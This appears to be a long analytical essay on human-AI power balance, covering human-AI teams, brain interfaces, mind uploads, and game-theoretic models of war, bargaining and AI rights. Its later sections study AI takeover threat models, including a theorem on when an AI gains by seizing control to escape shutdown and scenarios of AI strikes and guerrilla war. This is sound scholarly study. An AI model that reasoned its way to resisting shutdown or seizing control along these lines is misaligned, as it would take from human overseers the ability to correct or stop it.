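Chess programs have improved so much that human players now have little to add to their moves, but a human and a computer together once seemed able to beat either alone. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played a match the next year in which both players could consult computers. People later called such partnerships centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament that included grandmasters with their own machines. Kasparov concluded at the time that a good method of working with a computer could matter more than strength at chess.

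The same thing seems to happen outside chess. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

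A competent person can lower a machine's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time. Its human partner corrects 40 percent of its mistakes, which adds 2 percentage points, but wrongly overrules 5 percent of its correct answers, which subtracts 4.75. Together they are right about 92 percent of the time.

The AI in those experiments is very old by 2026 standards, so the average result matters less than the pattern that as AI improves, it outperforms people at more tasks, and adding a human partner makes the results worse in more of them. A trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in October 2024 is an early example. Fifty doctors diagnosed difficult cases, and half of the doctors had help from GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. Some of the doctors might have done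 better with training, since many had little practice with the model.

A more encouraging result came from a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. Because the experiment compared people who had AI with people who didn't, it is good evidence that a company should give AI to its staff, but little evidence about whether the company will still need the staff. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more relevant to that question, because a model produced the core of it with no human input.

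Even a person who makes no mistakes can slow an AI down. If a project would take a person 100 hours and an AI works 50 times faster, the AI alone needs two hours. If a person has to do 5 percent of the work, the team needs 5 + 95/50 = 6.9 hours, more than three times as long. Doubling the person's speed would cut this to 4.4 hours, still more than twice as long as the AI alone.

This delay may be worth accepting, because a person who adds nothing to the quality of the work can still refuse to approve it, and that veto may be the only power the person has left. But a competitor that removed its human reviewers would gain speed, just as a team in Armstrong's race does by cutting its precautions. Close partnership with AI could also weaken the human partner. When Émile Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, about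 two-thirds raised their hands. Torres argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that students who depend on AI in this way might experience losing it as a kind of reversible brain damage.

### If only a few people could upgrade

Enhanced people might lose to AI and still gain power over everyone else. Torres asks who will own the computers that merged minds depend on, and expects billionaires to exclude the other 99.9 percent. Early prices suggest that access to enhancement would depend on wealth. Heliospect charged up to $50,000, and Merge Labs' gene therapy could cost several times as much.

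This exclusion is less certain than Torres claims. Companies usually make more money by selling a product widely, and smartphones spread from almost no one to most of the world's population in less than 20 years. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces as a way for "anyone" to interact with AI. Altman's original essay also called for a single team whose members all care about one another's welfare. But who gets an enhancement first could matter even if everyone gets it eventually. If it made people much better at science, business or politics, the first to have it could use a 20-year lead to secure property and positions of power that they would keep afterwards.

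Genetic enhancement would probably spread more slowly than a device, because parents can choose it only for their children. It could also separate enhanced families from others over generations if enhanced people mostly had children with one another. But a gain of a few IQ points would be small compared with existing differences between people, and today's most intelligent people do not rule the rest.

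People could face severe social pressure to accept an upgrade. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that those who refuse "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If employers or armies came to require implants, people could refuse only by giving up their income.

A cheap and popular interface could concentrate power in another way. Its users would be more capable than before, but they would depend on the manufacturer for repairs and software updates, and on an AI company for the intelligence it connects them to. Musk wants to prevent corporations from monopolising machine intelligence, but he owns both Neuralink and an AI company. OpenAI is an investor in Merge Labs.

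### Whose power it would be

Kurzweil expects the machine part of people's minds to become much larger than the biological part. Asked in WNYC Studios' *The future brain* whether they would then cease to be human, he replied, "We will be very much human." He argues that humans have extended themselves with tools ever since one of them picked up a stick to reach a higher branch. Torres accepts that people have long combined themselves with technology, but thinks that minds without bodies, able to share memories, would be a new species.

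Whether a merged mind counts as human matters less for the division of power than whether the brain or the AI prevails when they want different things. On Kurzweil's figures, the brain would supply perhaps a millionth of the computing power. It could still be in charge, but only if the rest of the system were built to obey it. In an EA Forum post, Strad suggests that joining AI to people would tie its goals to theirs, but also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it. A connection lets the brain and the AI exchange information, but it does not by itself make their goals agree. Merging therefore still requires solving the alignment problem, and it adds the danger that a misaligned system would have direct access to someone's brain.

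That access could change what the person wants. They would still get what they wanted, and so would count as powerful by the usual definition, even if their wishes came from the machine. As evidence that the merge has already begun, Altman wrote, "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," and added that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. If this is an early stage of merging, it has so far given some of his power to the software.

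One possible test is whether people, before merging, would have approved of the wishes they had afterwards. The test is imperfect, since education also gives people wishes they would not otherwise have had, and few would say that it takes away their power. It would be hardest to apply to someone who had kept nothing of the original brain. Chalmers thought that people would probably have to replace the whole brain, and so become uploads, to match the speed and capacity of machines.

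## Uploaded people as competitors

An upload would run entirely as software, so it would have no biological brain to slow it down. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared making an upload to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can move it without understanding how it works, and engineers might likewise copy a mind without understanding thought. They would need a good model of each type of small brain part, such as a neuron, and a record of how all the parts of one person's brain connect and what state each is in.

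Imitating what a person says is much easier, but it does not produce an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It would probably invent a memory if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

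### Scanning, modelling and computing

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, joined by about 170 trillion connections called synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, estimates that a description of all this wiring would fit into about two petabytes. Collecting the information is much harder than storing it. In the standard method, technicians cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph every slice, and software traces each neuron from one slice to the next.

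In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty microscopes would need about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, and checking the results by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. AI has made tracing neurons much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

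The engineers would also need to know how neurons respond to signals and how they change with experience. Scientists understand the responses fairly well but not the changes, partly because the microscopes that can resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses for days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that an emulation without learning rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might resemble the original person after long use of a mind-altering drug. Neither emulation would be much of a competitor, because it could not reliably learn a job.

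The same post estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. By its estimates, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. It puts an upload's top speed at about five times that of a living person, because the chips have to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of the upload's time. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each update, but the calculations alone take about 11.

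### How far the work has got

Although scientists have known for nearly four decades how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, nobody has yet faithfully emulated the worm. But maps of larger nervous systems are arriving quickly. In September 2026 an international team published the wiring of all 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

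In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses that controls a virtual body. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called it "still very much a work-in-progress". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that Eon had combined existing models, apparently without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after the announcement, another team showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also drive a virtual fly body. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a fly's own wiring is producing it.

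Stanford researchers announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November. They plan to train it on data they will collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model might predict brain activity well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons optimistically estimates that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he thinks the date could be off by 20 to 50 years. Even that emulation would probably not be a copy of a particular person that could keep learning.

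### Copying, speed and editing

Uploaded people could gain the advantage of numbers that armies and large companies have today, without having to recruit anyone. Even a genius is only one worker, but an upload of an ordinary accountant could become 100,000 accountants as fast as factories could supply the computers. None of the copies would need to be raised or trained.

A fast upload would have more time to think between a rival's moves. Hanson imagined uploads 7 millimetres tall who think and move about 260 times as fast as humans. Even at five times human speed, an upload could do five weeks of preparation while its opponent did one. Hanson recognised that the advantage is smaller in jobs that involve waiting for other people or machines.

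Editing would let uploads improve by trial and error. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes giving thousands of copies of one person different kinds of teaching, or the software equivalent of drugs and brain surgery. Most of the surgery would probably do harm, but the experimenters could delete the failures and make the next generation from the best result without needing to understand why it worked. Living people could not, and presumably would not, take part in such experiments.

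Copying would also disrupt political power. If every copy had a vote, the person who could pay for the most copies could win an election. If copies had no vote, most of the population might have no say in the laws that governed them.

### How copying would drive down wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She is willing to copy herself if the copy could repay a loan for its computer and still earn enough to find life worth living. She or her copies will keep copying until wages fall to the lowest level she accepts. Other uploads may refuse to copy themselves, but wages will still fall if even a few are willing.

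Suppose that 1,000 lawyers earn $100 an hour and that running an upload costs $10 an hour. The wage *w* falls with the number of lawyers *N* according to

*w* = 100 × √(1,000/*N*).

| Lawyers | Hourly wage | Total paid per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 4,000 | $50 | $200,000 |
| 25,000 | $20 | $500,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $1,000,000 |

A human lawyer who needs $30 an hour has to leave the profession once there are about 11,000 lawyers. If the uploads will work for no more than their running costs, copying stops when there are 100,000 lawyers. Clients then get 100 times as much legal work for ten times the money, and the million dollars an hour they pay all goes to whoever supplies the computers. If computers were scarce, copying would also push up the price of computers, and the wage would stop falling sooner.

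This process would not begin at the costs estimated in 2026. An hour of an upload's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, so computing would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper before an upload could match the price of a professional who charges $200 an hour.

Hanson expected biological humans to live on capital once they could no longer live on wages. In the example, a former lawyer who owned a ten-thousandth of the computers would take in $100 an hour before expenses, as much as she used to earn. Someone who owned nothing but skills would be ruined. Hanson recommended that governments tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying, because copying would raise total wealth. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

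Most of the new workers might be copies of very few people. The first uploads would have more experience and a proven record, so Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen could fill almost every job. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on the same scenario ("em" is short for emulation), most workers descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive humans, and the economy doubles about once a month. Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* reports that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

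The most-copied people would not necessarily have the most power, because each copy would earn barely enough to keep running and would depend on its creditors and on the owners of its computer. Hanson also doubted that uploads would seize other people's property. He argued that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be the next victims. This argument resembles Bostrom's point about coup plotters who exclude one another. It is weaker for copies of one person, because they have fewer differences to divide them. If they trusted one another, they could bargain or fight as one competitor.

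### Groups of copies as single competitors

Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. His argument that such groups would come to dominate has four main premises:

1. The freedom to delete copies makes a group much more productive.
2. Some people suitable for uploading would accept deletion.
3. A group can keep its members' values the same.
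4. Neither law nor competition from ordinary groups prevents superorganisms from expanding.

Much of the gain in productivity comes from saving an uploaded worker's state when she is at her best. For each short task, the group starts a copy from that state and deletes it afterwards. A person who works eight hours a day at an average of 70 percent of her best does the equivalent of 5.6 hours at her best. Fresh copies could work at her best for all 24 hours, doing 4.3 times as much on the same computer.

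The premise that copies would accept deletion is plausible, because a whole group could be copied from one willing person. Some soldiers already give their lives for their country, and a copy that died would leave others to carry on its projects. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

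Keeping values the same is harder, because copies have different experiences and may come to want different things. Shulman proposes testing copies thoroughly and replacing each with the saved original before it has time to change. But a worker who is repeatedly reset forgets what she has learned. The group could save a new version after she had learned something useful, but her loyalties might have changed too. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that copies of a single version would innovate less. Copies that adapted to different jobs would do them better, and there may be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind.

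A group could probably manage this trade-off for routine work. It would have more trouble with research or war, where its members' experience is valuable. Another danger is that a hidden flaw or disloyalty in the saved version would appear in every copy at once.

Identical values do not guarantee cooperation either, since two copies of a selfish person would quarrel because each puts itself first. Hanson thought contracts could provide most of the benefits of a superorganism more cheaply. For example, a person could agree before being copied that the copy would end its life when it could no longer pay for its computer. Enforcing these contracts would take courts and police, but uploads would need those anyway to stop others from stealing copies of them.

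Law could also forbid mass deletion, but Shulman thinks a country that did so would fall behind. If its economy doubled every eight weeks while a less restrictive country's doubled every four, the second would grow about 90 times as much in a year. This assumes factories could produce computers at that pace. An upload that needed thousands of chips would be hard to hide, so law would work much better against early uploads than against later ones that needed few chips.

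Superorganisms might be unusually dangerous in war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built new computers, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. It would still need enough hardware to recover, so an enemy that understood this would target its chip factories.

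Several superorganisms could form a singleton without fighting. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would search every member's territory for forbidden weapons. After each visit, the inspectors would return to their saved states and forget any secrets they had seen. This addresses the risk that inspectors might also be spies, but it requires every side to trust the computer that runs them, which states would find difficult while computers remain easy to hack.

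Hanson concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but that it gives little reason to expect one that covers the world. That conclusion seems better for a market with working courts. Shulman's argument is stronger where there is no court, as between states. It also applies to copies that were never human, and companies already start many sessions of an AI model from the same saved state.

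### Whether uploads or AI would come first

If uploads came before human-level AI, the people who financed them, owned their computers or were uploaded themselves would at first hold power. One reason Hanson expected this order was that AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field usually told him their field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in that time, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has progressed far faster since then.

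*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. Hanson also thought delay would increase inequality, since cheaper computers would let the first uploads multiply faster. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their processors. If processors were easy to steal, however, power could go to the best hackers, and Hanson warned that thieves might turn one stolen upload into millions of slaves.

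A world of uploads might soon produce AI. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, called emulation "not a stable resting point" but thought it might help people build safe AI. Fast uploads could do safety research, though they could also speed up the AI research that makes safety work urgent.

If AI came before uploads, whoever controlled the AI, or the AI itself if nobody did, would decide whether anyone was uploaded. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even a superintelligence would need at least six months, and probably over a year, to make the first upload. Neurons for experiments take one to three months to mature, and tests on mice would have to follow. The chips needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading 2026 AI model, or roughly 200 copies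 of a later model that needed 100 chips. Like biological humans before them, uploads would lose their jobs to AI and need capital to live on, although they might keep their legal standing as people.

Trying to make uploads arrive first could backfire. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that brain research might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without being a copy of anyone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the same objection. Solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would help AI developers without producing a person. Using machine learning to fill the gaps in a partial emulation would make it more capable but less human.

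According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Emulation depends less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on building better tools for copying them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be among the first uploads.

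The objection was more important when AI seemed far away. Developers have since built today's systems without a detailed model of the brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The same progress makes uploads very unlikely to come first unless governments halt AI. *AI 2040* recommends a delay until 2040, but even that would end several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. A longer halt would also have to cover AI based on brain research, or developers could use partial emulations to get around it.

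## War and bargaining between humans and AI

Enhancement and uploading are unlikely to arrive in time to make people AI's equals unless governments hold AI back for decades. Without such a delay, unmodified humans would have to deal with AI using the armies, property and control of power stations they have now. A war could ruin both sides, so each would have a reason to settle. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this idea to humans and AI systems with roughly human abilities and conflicting goals. Goldstein thinks there is a significant risk that they would fight anyway.

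The AI systems would not need a government of their own to come into conflict with humans. Goldstein imagines that they would first go on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money through digital currencies and pay for joint protection. Less organised systems could wage a guerrilla war inside a country that treated them as slaves.

### The bargaining range

Suppose AI and humanity are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. In a war, AI wins with probability *p*, the fighting destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. AI can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and will accept anything above that. Humans can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so they will concede anything up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range runs from

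*p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*),

and its width is *d*. If *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both prefer any deal that gives AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

A stronger side gets a better deal, but the range of acceptable deals does not shrink. With *p* = 0.9, AI's share would be between 0.72 and 0.92. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why the weaker side should still prefer to settle. If humans offer AI exactly what it expects from fighting, they keep everything the war would have destroyed.

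Some disputes are over things that nobody can divide, such as control of an AI's off-switch. Powell argues that even these disputes leave a range of bargains that both sides would prefer to war. The two sides could draw lots, with each having the same chance of winning as it would in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

### Disagreement about who would win

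The bargaining range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about their chances. Suppose AI puts its chance of victory at 0.7, while humans put AI's chance at 0.4. With *d* = 0.2, AI will not accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and humans will not concede more than 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. In general, no deal exists if AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds the humans' estimate of it by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 here. If each side underestimates its own chance of winning, the range becomes wider.

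Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree widely about each side's chance of winning a war. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Both sides would have reason to bluff, and neither would have much evidence for checking the other's claims. Many people might also assume that AI will always be docile. If they put its chance of victory at zero, they would concede at most 0.2 of the pot, and AI would refuse that offer if it put its own chance above 0.25.

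Goldstein recommends better tests of military ability, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. AI forecasters might also help, now that they forecast about as well as the best humans, but people would have to trust an AI's estimate of how well AI would fight.

Better information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that in models where only uncertainty causes war, a state that knows its opponent's demands always prefers to meet them. This fits the 1930s poorly. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain became certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by uncertainty. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength well. Accurate tests of AI could similarly convince humans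 that they were about to lose their advantage and should act while they still had it.

Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, even when the conditions hold, whether a particular war breaks out is a matter of chance, like a coin toss. If Gartzke is right, the model can show what would make a war with AI more likely, but it cannot predict whether one will happen.

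### Shifts in power

Humans could have reason to attack even if both sides agreed about everything. Consider two rounds of bargaining, each over a pot worth 1, and suppose AI's chance of victory rises from 0.3 in the first round to 0.9 in the second. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of each pot. Humans who fight immediately can expect

0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot, worth 1. In the second round AI makes the offer, and it needs to give humans only what they would expect to get from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, and they do better by attacking immediately, even if AI offers them everything in the first round.

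Both sides would gain if AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.2 of the second pot. Humans would then get up to 1.2 in total, and AI would get 0.8 instead of the 0.48 it could expect from an early war. But by the second round AI is much stronger and has no reason to keep its promise, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

The outcome in this example depends on who makes the later offer. If humans made it, AI would accept 0.72, and peace would be worth up to 1.28 to humans. A deal would also be possible if the rise were to 0.8 instead of 0.9. A longer future makes war more likely, because each further round at 0.9 adds 0.56 to the value to humans of fighting now and only 0.08 to the value of peace.

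Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war, including wars over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Goldstein thinks disputes over AI self-improvement would be of this kind, because any deal that lets AI improve itself makes it stronger in the next negotiation, while a deal that gives humans an off-switch makes it weaker. He also cites Fearon's argument that two sides can often keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts smoothly. But AI might gain some abilities suddenly, so Goldstein recommends capping the growth of its capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would have to bind every developer, which is difficult because states and companies are competing.

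Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterrence costs something every year, while a successful war removes the threat for good. If guarding against AI took 5 percent of output each year, 40 years of it would cost as much as a war that destroyed two years' output. Humans who expected to guard against AI forever might decide that fighting was cheaper.

### Keeping a war limited

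A war can stop short of total destruction. Goldstein models the decision whether to limit it as a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma between racing states. The table gives AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war, but a side that holds back when the other does not gets nothing. On these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a side is more than 50 percent sure its opponent will too.

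The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents often reach this confidence without talking, by using focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone. When people try to guess the same positive number as a stranger, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point for limits on the fighting. Such limits work best when they protect both sides, since a country spares its enemy's cities partly because it wants its own to be spared.

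Goldstein fears that humans and AI would have few limits of this kind. AI may have no civilians, and biological weapons would not hurt it. Its data centers may be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people. He suggests separating civilian from military AI, giving AI its own territory (perhaps in Antarctica), or publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such lists for nuclear war in 1955.

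The price lists seem the most practical of these ideas, because large data centers are easy to identify and AI would need them. The lists would deter much less if AI could keep copies of itself on smaller machines. Giving AI a territory would create a clearer border, but AI could also use the territory as a base, which could cause the shift in power that humans feared.

### The confrontation theorem

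Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, examines when an AI would do better to seize control than to remain under human control, without modeling bargaining. In the model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it runs. It values a reward one period later only γ times as much, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient. Humans shut it down with probability *s* in each period. The AI can end this danger by taking over, but it loses *C* and one period's reward by doing so.

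Staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)) to the AI, and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. A takeover therefore pays if *C* is less than

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)).

| Patience (γ) | Risk of shutdown per period (*s*) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | below zero |

A patient AI would give up nearly 49 periods of reward to escape a 1 percent risk, while a very impatient one would not rebel even if it could do so without giving up any reward.

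Saklakov then adds a human authority that knows the AI's incentives and can either trust it or shut it down first. Under his theorem, no peaceful equilibrium is stable if the AI would lose nothing by taking over. Humans expect betrayal and shut the AI down first, and the AI has no reason to cooperate because it expects this. If the AI would lose by taking over, peace is possible but not certain, since humans might still shut it down if they wrongly suspected it.

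Much of this follows from the assumption that every takeover succeeds. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability *w* and failure means permanent shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and *s* = 1 percent, staying under control is worth 50.25 to the AI and attempting a takeover is worth 99*w* − *C*, where *C* is the value the AI loses by making the attempt. The AI then needs about a 51 percent chance of success even if *C* is 0, and about 61 percent if *C* is 10. Saklakov's result therefore applies much better to an AI that can already overpower humanity than to one that might fail.

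The fixed risk of shutdown is just as important, because an AI that believed a human promise never to shut it down would lose by taking over. In the model, humans cannot make that promise. Shutdown is also a total loss for the AI in the model, although an AI that cared only about some result in the world might not mind being replaced by a successor with the same goal. On the other hand, a takeover brings the AI safety but no additional resources, which understates the temptation for an ambitious system.

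Saklakov's result about aligned AI is less informative. He models an aligned AI as one that faces an enormous penalty for confrontation, then shows that such an AI never confronts anyone. This is true, but the hard part is giving an AI such values and verifying that it has them.

### Legal rights as a way to peace

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more profitable instead of making AI easier to control. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A company gains by shutting down or retraining a system with the wrong goals, but if the system fights back, everyone is in danger. Threatening it with punishment would not help, because it already expects shutdown. They give the choices these illustrative payoffs, with AI's first:

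| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in RAND's model of racing, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A right not to be deleted may not be enough to keep AI from rebelling. Salib and Goldstein model the right as a transfer from humans, who go on exploiting the AI but treat it better. If humans give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they would get from a one-sided attack, an obedient AI gets more than the 1,000 it would get from rebelling, and humans still get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, there isn't enough to give AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would honour a right that required them to give up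 so much.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time in return for a vaccine formula. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

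There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. A 1999 survey found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. And none of this evidence concerns a trading partner that might soon become far stronger than the other.

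The figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction γ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if γ is above 0.9994. With γ = 0.999, even infinitely many exchanges are worth only 3,000, so attacking is worth more. Larger or more frequent exchanges would make trade preferable for a less patient AI. With one exchange a day, AI could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade, but with one a week, by only about 3 percent. AI is therefore most dangerous here when it is impatient, the reverse of Saklakov's result.

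Trade also leaves the two sides in a stag hunt, where each does best if both trade, but a side that expects an attack does better to attack. If the series of exchanges is worth 6,000, each side needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the other will trade. If it is worth 10,000, 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AI becomes dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate. They argue that the grant would be reversible, because they expect people to unite to withdraw the rights after a serious attack. That reassures humans, but rights that are easy to withdraw give AI less reason to expect lasting cooperation.

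The most serious objection to giving AI rights is that they would let it accumulate the money it needs to win a later war. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, and that rights might then delay a war but make it worse. They would deny AI any right to privacy, to copy itself freely or to improve itself, and would require it to report how it uses its computing power. An AI with property would at least have something to lose if it broke these rules. But governments would have to enforce the rules constantly, against systems that were making many people rich.

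In the earlier two-round example, trade that gave humans just over 0.04 more in the first round would make peace worthwhile. With a third round at *p* = 0.9, they would need more than 0.52. Trade can therefore compensate for a modest shift in power, but it has to be very profitable to compensate for a lasting one. It also requires humans to have something AI wants. If supplying humans used up the resource AI most lacked, such as energy, AI would do better to take the power stations than to trade.

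### When one side can win easily

All these proposals assume that AI would expect a war to be damaging or risky. Goldstein excludes systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, comparing them to people who step on ant-hills, to whom models of conflict do not apply. Salib and Goldstein likewise expect rights to make a difference only for systems of moderate power. They write that if the first candidates for rights could already defeat humanity with almost no losses, humans would die whether or not AIs received rights.

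The formula still gives a bargaining range in such a case, but it leaves humans very little. If AI would win with probability 0.99 and a war would destroy 1 percent of the pot, humans could keep between about 1 and 2 percent. Even that share would not be secure, because an AI that could win so easily could take it at any time.

Humans could improve their position by making victory less valuable to AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, since AI needs these chips more than people do. If the system raised the share of the pot that war would destroy to 40 percent, humans could keep up to about 41 percent of the pot, even with a 1 percent chance of winning. But an AI strong enough to win 99 times out of 100 might well disable the system before attacking, and a false alarm could set it off in peacetime.

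## Whether rivalry among superintelligences would protect humans

A single AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses would have little reason to offer people a good deal. Humans might fare better if several superintelligences existed and each had to worry about the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively believe this, so they hope the laggard survives in their model of lag, attack and defence.

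### Safety in numbers

Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of being safe. If many survive, about a tenth should be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to survive in the second case because they would almost certainly have some powerful allies. Even if most AIs were misaligned, humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

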